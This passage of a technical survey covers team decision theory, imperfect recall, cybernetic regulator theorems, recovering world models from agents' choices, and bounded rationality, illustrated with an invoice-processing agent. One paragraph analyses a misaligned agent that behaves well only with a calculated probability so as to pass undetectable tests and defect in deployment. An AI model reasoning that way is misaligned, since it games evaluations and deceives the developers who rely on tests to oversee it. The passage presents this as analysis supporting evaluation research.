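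The theorem covers only exact answers in the worst case, but Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) later proved that guaranteeing an answer within a fixed error of the optimum is also NEXP-hard. Both are worst-case results, so a particular team's problem may not be hard. A search method may find excellent policies for a warehouse or a group of invoice agents, but in general nobody can quickly find out how far those policies are from the best.

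Communication makes the problem easier if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, extend the Dec-POMDP with a phase in each step in which agents send messages before they act. In their model, finding an optimal policy for the team is NEXP-complete without communication. It is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier, when agents can communicate without losing reward. Agents that share every observation in this way are in effect a single decision maker, as in a static team. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that every agent knows the full model.

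When messages carry a penalty, the team also has to decide which ones are worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe used their model to examine STEAM, Tambe's earlier system for coordinating software agents. Tambe had reported one case of poor performance in a system built on STEAM as an anomaly. In the model, the cause was a general tendency to send unnecessary messages, which appeared across a significant range of tasks.

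### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Many teams fall between these extremes, because their members share some of their information and keep the rest private. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2013) turns such a team problem into a problem for one imaginary decision maker.

1. At each step, divide what each member knows into common information, which every member has, and private information.
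2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information.
3. The coordinator gives each member a *prescription*, which is a rule from that member's private information to an action. It cannot choose the actions directly because it does not know the private information.
4. Each member applies its prescription to what it privately knows, and the state changes.
5. Some new information becomes common, such as a payment everyone can see. The coordinator uses it, together with the prescriptions it gave, to update its probabilities over the state and the members' private information. It then returns to step 3.

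The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP whose actions are prescriptions, so it can solve the problem backwards from the last step. The team does not need a real coordinator, because every member has the common information and can compute the same prescriptions, provided they have agreed in advance how to break ties.

Suppose each invoice agent privately sees a record, either clean or suspect, that is right 80% of the time. With two possible records and two actions, approve or reject, each agent has four possible prescriptions. Suppose the coordinator tells the first agent to approve only if its record is clean. When the second agent sees an approval, it knows the record was clean, and the probability that the invoice is valid rises from 50% to 80%. If the first agent had been told to approve regardless of its record, the second agent would have learned nothing from the approval.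 The coordinator therefore takes signalling into account when it chooses a prescription.

The method helps most when the members share a lot of information and have little that is private. An agent with ten private yes-or-no facts and two actions has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible prescriptions at each step. In Witsenhausen's problem, the controllers share no observations, so the coordinator would have to choose both complete rules without seeing anything, which is the same as the original problem.

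### One agent as a team of its own moments

An agent has *perfect recall* if it can reconstruct its own earlier observations and actions whenever it makes a decision. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*. The methods for teams apply to an agent with imperfect recall if we treat the agent at each decision as a separate team member with only the information the agent has at that moment. Conversely, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) represents a team with limited communication as one agent that forgets.

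*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A *forgetful* agent has lost an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, but it knows which decision it is making now, so it can use a different rule for each one. An *absent-minded* agent does not know whether it has already made the decision it faces, so it has to use the same rule each time.

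Forgetting is harmless if the agent can settle its choices in advance, but it is a problem when the agent needs to be unpredictable. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a penalty taker picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. If she always picks left, the goalkeeper can learn to expect it, but if she tosses a coin each time, the choices match only half the time. The game has no Nash equilibrium if she has to randomise separately at each decision. She could solve the problem by consulting the same coin toss both times, but that would be a form of memory.

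Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the best-known case of absent-mindedness. A driver on a motorway has two exits ahead that look the same, and at either exit cannot remember whether there was an earlier one. In Fox and colleagues' version, taking the first exit yields 0, taking the second yields 4, and taking neither yields 1. A driver with a memory would skip the first exit, take the second and get 4. The absent-minded driver cannot plan to do this, because any rule applies at both exits. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1.

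The driver can do better by tossing a suitably weighted coin at each exit. If it continues with probability p, its expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a single agent with perfect recall never gains from randomising. They also note that the problem arises when people run many copies of one agent that cannot communicate. Copies that follow the same deterministic rule in the same situation all do the same thing, even when the group would do better if they acted differently.

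### What should the driver believe at an exit?

Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and now reaches an exit. Theorists disagree about what probability the driver should assign to this being the first exit.

*Thirders* count visits. In 90 trips, the driver reaches the first exit 90 times and the second exit 60 times, so the probability of being at the first is 90/150, or 60%. *Halvers* reply that the driver was certain to reach an exit, so getting there is no evidence about how the trip will end. They keep the probabilities from the planning stage, which are 1/3 for a trip that ends at the first exit, 2/9 for the second and 4/9 for neither. (The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, where the two sides give 1/3 and 1/2 as the probability of a coin toss.)

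The driver must also consider what its choice affects. Under *causal decision theory*, it assumes that if it changes its mind at this exit, it still follows the plan at the other. Under *evidential decision theory*, it treats its choice here as evidence that it chooses the same way at both exits. Tewolde and colleagues describe two combinations of beliefs and decision theory that each support the original plan.

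In the first combination, the driver is a thirder and uses causal decision theory. Exiting now has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit has an expected payoff of 2, because the driver will then take the second exit with probability 1/3. The expected payoff of continuing now is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are equally good, the driver has no reason to stop following its coin.

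In the second combination, the driver is a halver and uses evidential decision theory. Any new probability p would apply at both exits, and its expected payoff is again 4p − 3p². The best choice is still 2/3.

Mixing the two combinations can lower the driver's payoff. A thirder that uses evidential decision theory calculates that switching to p = 1/3 would raise its expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if it follows that reasoning on every trip, its average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. Either answer about the probability works for choosing an action, as long as the driver combines it with the matching decision theory.

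Even a matching combination guarantees only that the best plan passes the test, and worse plans may pass it too. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which an agent chooses among L, C and R at one kind of decision, which it may face twice, and between X and Y at another. Its expected payoff is 5lrx + ry, where l, r, x and y are the probabilities of choosing L, R, X and Y. Mixing L and R equally and choosing X yields the maximum, 1.25. Choosing R and Y yields only 1, but it passes the evidential test because changing the rule for only one kind of decision does not raise the expected payoff. Choosing C and X yields 0 and still passes the causal test, because changing the choice at a single visit does not raise it either. Person-by-person optima in teams have the same problem.

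### Algorithms for agents that forget

If the whole decision tree is available, a computer can find the best plan for an agent with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the problem is NP-hard for an agent with imperfect recall. This result is consistent with Bernstein's because a tree is usually far larger than the compact description of a Dec-POMDP.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmarks for such problems and compared algorithms on 61 instances. Some are random decision trees. Others involve searching for suitable candidates under a privacy rule that requires the agent to forget everyone it rejected. A third group involves testing an AI system in simulation before deployment.

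A simple version of the testing problem has the same mathematics as the absent-minded driver problem. Suppose an agent prefers behaviour that its developer considers bad. In deployment, bad behaviour is worth 10 to the agent and good behaviour 1, and it gets 0 if it fails a test. The agent cannot tell a test from deployment and does not remember earlier tests. If it behaves well with probability g and there is one test, its expected payoff is g × (g + 10(1 − g)) = 10g − 9g², which is highest at g = 5/9. With two tests the best g is 20/27, and with nine or more the agent does best by always behaving well. These results hold only if the agent cannot recognise a test.

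The 2026 study compares Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with faster methods that search for plans no small change can improve. Some of these methods use *regret matching*. For each kind of decision, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture of actions, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. Regret matching needs no step size, whereas the researchers had to try several for gradient descent.

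| Method | Converged within the limits | Matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98% | 61% |
| RM⁺, a form of regret matching | 90% | 70% |

On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, RM⁺ reached the same value in 7 minutes that gradient descent reached in 45. In the cases that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail, the faster methods also found the best plan whenever Gurobi finished. But on one random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a plan worth 0.69 when its time ran out, while the median result of each faster method was at most 0.65. The researchers also built an example in which all the faster methods end up arbitrarily far below the optimum.

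### When a language model's context is cut or summarised

A language-model agent on a long task may produce more text than fits in its context. The software around it then deletes the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. A model with imperfect recall fits if the agent could once tell two histories apart and now cannot. It cannot tell them apart if they leave it with the same context and the same results from any tool it could call.

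Suppose the invoice agent reads a warning about a supplier on Monday, and the software deletes it by Friday. If the agent can't reach another copy, the agent on Monday and the agent on Friday are like two team members who can't communicate. If the warning is still in a file, the agent can recover it, but it has to know that the file is worth opening, and reading it takes time. That case is closer to a decision about whether to spend time getting information.

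When the agent writes its own summary, writing it is an action that determines what the agent will later observe. The agent on Monday has to predict what its later decisions will depend on, as a team member does when it can send only one short message. If separate software writes the summary by a fixed rule, the summary is a noisy observation for the agent. In both cases, the theory assumes that someone has optimised the agent's policy for this pattern of forgetting. A model that learned mostly from complete transcripts may not have such a policy.

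Absent-mindedness also requires the agent to receive exactly the same context at two points in the same task. This could happen if the software crashes after the agent pays an invoice, then restarts the agent from the original prompt. The agent may then pay the invoice again. It could tell the two situations apart by using a timestamp, a step counter or a visible payment record.

A long context can also cause an agent to ignore the warning even though it is still in the context. This is not a failure of recall in the sense used here, because the agent has the information but doesn't use it. Restoring deleted text would not help, and a model of limited attention describes the agent better.

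## Cybernetic theorems about regulators and internal models

Team decision theory is a way to work out what agents should do, given what they observe. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Norbert Wiener and others founded in the 1940s, often start instead with a system that does its job and ask what it must contain. According to several of their theorems, and some recent ones about AI agents, a successful system must contain a model of its surroundings. If so, outsiders could learn something about the inside of an opaque agent just from its success. How much they could learn depends on what "model" means, which varies from theorem to theorem.

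### Regulation and requisite variety

A *regulator* is a system that acts to keep some variable near a target despite disturbances. A thermostat does this by *feedback*. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heater accordingly. A heater on a timer is *open-loop*, which means that it acts without measuring the variable it controls, so it does not compensate if someone leaves a window open.

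In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described regulation as a game in which a disturbance moves first, the regulator replies, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. His law of requisite variety limits how far the regulator can narrow the range of outcomes. *Variety* is the number of distinguishable states, often expressed as a logarithm in bits. The law holds provided that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

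Suppose an account is wrong by a whole number of euros from 0 to 7, with all eight errors equally likely, and the regulator can subtract either 0 or 4 euros. With two responses for eight errors, the regulator must use the same response for at least four of them. Subtracting the same amount from four different errors leaves four different outcomes, so no policy can leave fewer than four. The regulator achieves this minimum if it subtracts 4 whenever the error is 4 or more, which leaves errors of 0, 1, 2 and 3. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses 1, and the outcomes at least 3 − 1 = 2.

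Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which reduces variety without any response from the regulator, as thick walls do for a heated room.

The law of requisite variety applies only when the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. This condition is easy to forget, and it often fails. For example, an agent that rejects every invoice gives the same response to thousands of different invoices, and the outcome is always that nobody gets paid. This doesn't violate the law, because the condition isn't met.

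A regulator with enough responses also needs enough information to choose the right one. If it could subtract any amount from 0 to 7 euros but could detect only whether the error was at least 4, it would still leave at least four possible outcomes.

### What a bit of information can achieve

Touchette and Lloyd made this point about information exact in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure disorder by entropy, the average uncertainty about the state in bits. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, and a known state has an entropy of 0. Their bound is

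ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller with feedback achieves. On the right, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observing the state, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state X and the controller C, which is the number of bits of information the controller has about the state. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, states that one bit of information improves on open-loop control by at most one bit.

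Suppose a setting in a supplier's account is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the agent can switch it. Without information, switching doesn't change the odds, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. A check that is right 80% of the time gives the agent about 0.28 bits of information. If the agent switches the setting whenever the check reports an error, the setting ends up right 80% of the time. This lowers the entropy to about 0.72 bits, a reduction of about 0.28 bits, which is exactly the most the bound allows.

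The bound ignores whether the outcome is any good. An action that made every setting wrong would remove the whole bit with no observation at all. The value of information, by contrast, depends on payoffs: the 80% invoice check carries 0.28 bits even when the payoffs make it worthless. (Some models of limited attention charge for information in these same units.)

The bound also applies to a single step of control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general convex costs.

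### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known claim about what a regulator must contain is the title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They write in the abstract that making a model is necessary rather than optional, and that a brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

In their set-up, the regulator responds to the system's state, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is successful if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy.

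1. Suppose that in some state the regulator randomises between two responses with different outcomes. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so shifting all the weight to one of the two outcomes lowers it. A successful regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within a state.
2. It could still randomise between responses that have the same outcome, but this adds complexity for no gain. The simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

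The theorem therefore shows that the response of the simplest successful regulator is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby count this function as a model. In the euro example, it assigns "subtract 0" to errors of 0 to 3 and "subtract 4" to errors of 4 to 7, so it distinguishes only two groups among the eight states.

The theorem proves much less than the original paper's title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so it doesn't show that *every* good regulator is a model. They credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing this earlier in blog posts.

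*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the more damaging objection that the function can be constant, giving the same response in every state. The agent that rejects every invoice always produces the same outcome and follows a very simple rule, so it is a perfect regulator by this standard, but its "model" contains nothing about invoices. Even a function that varies with the state doesn't predict what will happen next.

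The stronger reading still appears in recent work. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) take the theorem to mean that a good regulator contains a good approximation of the system, and they describe a one-to-one mapping between the two, but the proof supports neither claim.

### Two repairs from 2025

Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan but change what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses a *good set*, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset R such that whenever the agent and environment start in R, they stay in R.

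The observer can then interpret an agent in internal state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. The theorem states that these beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief, the action and the reading leave possible. It may also include other states, since the definition allows the agent to forget.

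For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. The sensor reports only when the room reaches 19 °C or 22 °C. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 22 °C. If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, it stays between 19 and 22 °C forever.

An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20, 21 or 22 °C. After one heating step from "on", the room must be at 20, 21 or 22 °C. If the sensor reports nothing, the room must be at 20 or 21 °C, which fits the "on" belief. If the sensor reports 22 °C, the thermostat switches to "off". The new belief includes the true temperature, but the thermostat does not keep the exact reading.

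This theorem covers every good regulator in their deterministic setting, including those that are more complex than necessary. But the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. They attribute to it an unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Because both satisfy the theorem, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designers must start by building a model.

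The beliefs that the theorem attributes to an agent also belong partly to the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which set R to use. If an auditor sees that an invoice agent keeps its accounts in balance, the theorem lets the auditor describe the agent as having beliefs, but it provides no evidence that the agent looks ahead.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The regulator is good if it makes the world's output simpler, so that the gap Δ between K of the output without the regulator and K of the output with it is positive. The regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information:

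M(W : R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0

If programs are drawn at random, with each extra bit of length halving a program's probability, then Ruffini proves that the probability of any particular pair (W, R), given the observed output, is at most

C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^−Δ

where C is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap therefore halves the limit on the pair's probability.

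Such a pair is unlikely under this assumption, but it can exist. Suppose a factory's output would take a million bits to describe, and a regulator presses the emergency stop. The gap is close to a million bits, but a program that only presses a button is very short, so it can share only a few bits with the factory. Engineers deliberately design emergency stops, so we can learn little about them by assuming that programs are random. The bound also applies to each pair separately, so a large group of pairs can be likely even if each pair in it is unlikely. No algorithm can compute K in general, so researchers have to estimate it with compression software.

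### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham published a stricter result in control theory in 1976. Suppose cold weather would leave an unheated room 10 degrees below its target. If a controller heats in proportion to the remaining gap, say by 4 degrees for each degree of gap, the gap settles at 2 degrees, because 10 − 4 × 2 = 2. The controller can't close the gap completely, because with no gap it would stop heating.

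A second controller raises the heating at each step by half of the remaining gap. The gap shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and on towards zero, and the heating settles at 10 without having that value set in advance. The method still works if the heater is half or twice as strong as expected. It works because the controller stores a heating level that remains after the gap has closed, just as the cold remains. If the outside temperature rose and fell in a daily cycle, a stored constant would not be enough, and the controller would need an internal oscillation with a 24-hour period.

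The *internal model principle* generalises these examples. As Ruffini summarises it, a controller for a linear system whose rules do not change over time can remove the error completely and robustly only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. Similar results for nonlinear systems need further assumptions, and there is generally no complete version with the same guarantees.

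| Result | What counts as success | What "model" means | What the model can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest possible entropy of outcomes, by the simplest means | A function from the system's state to a response | Everything, if one response is enough |
| Virgo and colleagues | Never leaving the good set | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute | Everything, if the agent has one internal state |
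| Ruffini | An output with a shorter description than without the regulator | Information shared by two programs | Most of the world, though such pairs get a low probability |
| Internal model principle | An error that goes to zero even if the system's parameters change somewhat | A copy of the dynamics behind the disturbance | The rest of the system |

Only the internal model principle lets an outsider infer something specific about a controller's structure from its success. It is also the hardest to apply to a language-model agent, which is nonlinear and has no single numerical error to drive to zero.

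### Recovering the environment from a policy

Each of these regulators has one fixed task. An agent that rejects everything keeps payments at zero but fails at almost any other goal. Richens and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ stays the same over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state. A simple goal names a set of states and actions for the agent to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be put in sequence, and a composite goal is met by completing any one of several sequences. Its *depth n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's policy maps the history and a goal to an action. If the agent has *failure rate* δ, its probability of success on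 every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy can achieve.

The proof recovers P by offering the agent pairs of bets. Suppose resubmitting a stuck payment clears it with probability 0.8. An examiner asks the agent either to send a message first and then have at most k of the next ten resubmissions clear, or to query the database first and then have more than k clear. The first action commits the agent to one of these outcomes, so a good agent has to choose the more likely one.

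At k = 7, the chance that more than seven clear is 0.68, so the best agent queries the database. At k = 8, the chance that at most eight clear is 0.62, so it sends the message. The examiner sees the choice switch at 8 out of 10 and concludes that P is about 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might choose the wrong branch at k = 8, which would move the estimate by a tenth. With more attempts per goal, such mistakes move the estimate less.

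Richens and colleagues prove that for n > 1 the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt uses two steps of depth, so a goal with fifty attempts and the first action has depth 101. For P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 at this depth. With a failure rate of 0.9, the upper bound on the error is 0.18 at depth 101 and about 0.06 at depth 1001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must therefore still encode accurate probabilities.

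For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability being estimated. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015. An agent could therefore meet the conditions of the theorem without having learned that one payment in a hundred bounces.

The theorem gives no useful bound when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues show that no proof could give one. A *myopic* agent only needs to reach its goal state with its next action. Its choices can show which action is more likely to work, but not the probability that it will. They construct an optimal myopic agent whose policy is compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

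In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses this kind of case by proving that an approximate model is recoverable in fully observed environments when the agent does well on average over the test goals, even if its policy is random.

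Richens and colleagues suggest that an observer could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The theorem needs only the agent's choices, so the method could work without access to its weights. (Inferring an agent's goals is a different problem, in which the observer starts with a model of the environment.) But the recovered model describes the environment, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. The observer also needs another reason to believe that the agent's failure rate is low, because measuring that rate requires knowing the best achievable success rate, which depends on the same probabilities the observer wants to recover. The theorem also assumes that the environment is stationary and fully visible to the agent, but a company's records and suppliers change over time and are only partly visible to its invoice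 agent.

### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, which a language model usually doesn't do. For a random policy, the examiner looks for the point where the agent starts to choose the other branch more than half the time. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser. At depth 101, with P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 instead of 0.06.

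The failure rate must now be below one half. The two branches' probabilities add up to 1, so an agent that chooses by tossing a coin always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate. Its failure rate is therefore at most one half, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

The second extension is to environments that the agent only partly observes. The same error bound holds, even if every state looks identical to the agent. This is because the goals used in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that chooses its actions at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as necessary. Its only real decision is the first one, which requires knowing which count is more likely. The agent does not need to find out whether it has achieved the goal.

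Cifuentes also shows that the result fails if the goals are about observations instead of hidden states and every state gives the same observation. The best policy then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Adding a penalty for slowness might also break the result.

The wording of a deployed agent's goal therefore matters. "Make sure the supplier has the money" refers to the world, while "make the screen show *paid*" refers to something the agent observes. An agent that has learned only the second kind of goal may encode a good model of the screen but very little about bank transfers.

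A further theorem uses a much simpler test, in which each goal offers only two sequences instead of a huge number. For example, the examiner asks the agent to choose between one resubmission that fails and seven in a row that clear. If P is 0.8, the first has probability 0.20 and the second 0.21, so the best agent picks the seven. With eight in a row, the second probability falls to 0.17, and the agent picks the single failure. The examiner can work out from these two choices that P is between about 0.797 and 0.812. For policies that don't randomise, the error now shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

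### A decision maker that forecasts nothing

The political scientist John Steinbruner described the opposite kind of agent in *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974). He doubted that governments and large organisations choose by predicting and weighing the consequences of each option. In his cybernetic model, a decision maker watches a few feedback variables and has a small set of standard responses. When a variable leaves its tolerable range, the decision maker applies the matching response and watches whether the variable returns. It makes no forecasts and ignores all other information.

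An invoice agent could work this way, tracking only the number of unpaid invoices and the number of supplier complaints. It might approve invoices faster when many are unpaid and ask for a second check when there are many complaints. Under ordinary conditions, its record might look as good as that of an agent that estimates the probability of fraud for each invoice. Under Virgo's theorem, it would count as having beliefs if it stayed within an acceptable range, but those beliefs could be as minimal as the thermostat's.

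The two agents would behave differently when conditions or goals changed. If a fraudster sent false invoices, complaints wouldn't rise, because people don't complain about being overpaid. The feedback agent would keep paying until someone gave it another variable to watch. It would also have no response to an unfamiliar goal, such as having exactly three of next week's payments clear by Friday. Good results on one routine task therefore can't show which kind of agent produced them. A researcher could tell the agents apart by changing a fact that matters for the future but doesn't change the feedback variables. For example, only an agent that looks ahead would have a reason to act on a notice that a supplier will soon change banks.

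### Agent Cybernetics

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose cybernetics as the missing theory of language-model agents. They turn six classical ideas into design principles. An agent should

- use the result of each action in its next step;
- have enough variety in its outputs and internal states;
- return to its goal when it drifts;
- test unfamiliar software with harmless commands before relying on it;
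- monitor its own reasoning for problems such as loops;
- keep low-value text out of its context.

This is a position paper, and its main text contains no proofs or experiments. Some of the principles are based on theorems, but the theorems don't always support the advice.

Wang and colleagues, for example, state Ashby's law of requisite variety without its condition and conclude that an agent's outputs and its internal states must each have at least as much variety as its environment. This doesn't follow. An agent that can only approve or reject may handle ten thousand different invoices perfectly, because each one needs only one of two responses.

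Counting states also rarely reveals a shortage. Even a context of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), from a vocabulary of 50,000, has a variety of more than 15,000 bits. The agent's success usually depends on whether it has the information to select the right response and uses it. Part of the principle does hold, because better reasoning won't help if a task needs an action that no combination of the agent's tools can produce. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that can edit text but can't install the packages its program needs.

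The principle about context treats the context window as a communication channel of limited capacity. If the window is full, new text does push something else out. But Wang and colleagues also claim that a summary of a failed debugging attempt carries more mutual information about the right next action than the full error trace. That can't be true if the summary is made only from the trace, because it is then a garbling of the trace. The summary may still be easier to use.

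The remaining principles are closer to analogy. In cybernetics, *homeostasis* means keeping essential variables, such as body temperature, within a range in which the system survives. Wang and colleagues apply this to an agent that gradually loses track of its instructions, and recommend repeating the goal roughly every 20 to 50 steps in long coding tasks. That interval does not follow from a theorem. Repeating the goal restores lost information only if the software has deleted the instructions from the context.

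Other recommendations are that software should block further edits after a failed test until the agent has written a diagnosis, and should require human approval before any destructive command. These are reasonable hypotheses, and a developer could test them by running the same agent with and without each rule.

Wang and colleagues consider monitoring for loops the easiest and most valuable improvement, and say that current systems consistently lack it, but they report no measurements to support these claims. Such monitoring is plausibly easy to add, because a program that counts repeated commands needs only the log of the agent's actions. An operator could run it without knowing the agent's beliefs or goals.

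## Models of choice when attention and computation are costly

A warning about a supplier can be in an agent's context and still not affect what the agent does. Classical team theory cannot represent this failure because it assumes that team members make full use of whatever they observe. Models of *bounded rationality* can represent it because they treat attention or computation as scarce. These models differ on what is scarce and on whether the agent optimises anything.

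### Four meanings of "bounded"

The economist Herbert Simon, who began this research in the 1940s, held that real decision makers often *satisfice*. They look at options one at a time and stop at the first that reaches a preset aspiration level. Suppose an agent has to buy office supplies, quotes are equally likely to be anywhere between €900 and €1,000, and each quote takes €2 worth of effort to get. If the agent accepts the first quote of €920 or less, it looks at five quotes on average and pays €910, so its total outlay is €920. No other aspiration level does better. But a satisficer need not have calculated this level, and many agents that satisfice have a worse one. (Whether language-model agents stop searching at a sensible point is a question for experiments.)

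Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that Simon's approach describes many real decision makers but gives no general method for designing good ones. They also reject two standards from AI research. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no machine can do in a complex environment. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

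Their alternative is *bounded optimality*, which ranks programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest average payoff in its environment of all the programs its machine can run. Suppose the invoice agent has two minutes for each invoice and gets nothing for a late decision. A careful program needs five minutes and is always right, while a quick one needs one minute and is right 80% of the time. The quick program is better. On a machine three times as fast, the careful program finishes in 100 seconds and becomes the better choice.

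The economist Christopher Sims introduced *rational inattention*, in which all the facts are available and the agent decides how closely to look at them. Each unit of mutual information between the state and the agent's action lowers the agent's utility. According to *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026), the theory at first dealt mainly with continuous actions, such as setting a price. Matějka and McKay (2015) and Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) then worked out the case of a finite set of actions.

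Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a physical analogy in which an agent changes its own state when it computes, as a machine does when it uses energy. The agent follows a default policy if it does no processing, and the model penalizes departures from that policy.

| Model | What is scarce | What the model maximises |
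|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Search | Nothing; the agent stops at the first option that is good enough |
| Bounded optimality | The speed and memory of a given machine | Average payoff, over all programs the machine can run |
| Rational inattention | Attention to the state | Average payoff minus a price for information about the state |
| Information-theoretic bounded rationality | Processing that changes a default policy | Average payoff minus a price for departing from the default |

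### A default policy, reweighted

The last two models lead to the same formula. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, set out the mathematics. Let q(a) be the probability of action a under the default policy, P(a | w) its probability once the agent has processed state w, and u(a, w) the payoff. The agent maximises, on average over states,

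Σₐ P(a | w) u(a, w) − λ Σₐ P(a | w) ln [ P(a | w) / q(a) ]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from q. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. λ is the information cost per unit of divergence. With natural logarithms, a unit is about 1.44 bits.

To find the best policy, define

P*(a | w) = q(a) · exp(u(a, w)/λ) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σₐ q(a) · exp(u(a, w)/λ)

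Substituting this definition turns the objective into λ ln Z(w) minus λ times the divergence of P from P*. Only the divergence depends on the agent's choice of P, and it reaches its minimum of zero when P equals P*. The best policy is therefore the default policy with each action reweighted by exp(payoff/λ).

Suppose the invoice agent approves half of all invoices by default. Approving a valid invoice is worth 10, so at λ = 10 the formula multiplies the weight of approving by e and leaves the weight of rejecting unchanged. The agent then approves a valid invoice with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. At λ = 5, the probability is 88%. The agent wrongly approves an invalid invoice 27% of the time at λ = 10 and 12% of the time at λ = 5.

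| Information cost λ | Valid invoices approved | Information used (bits) | Average payoff | Payoff after information cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.16 | 2.31 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.47 | 3.81 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.94 | 4.93 | 3.63 |

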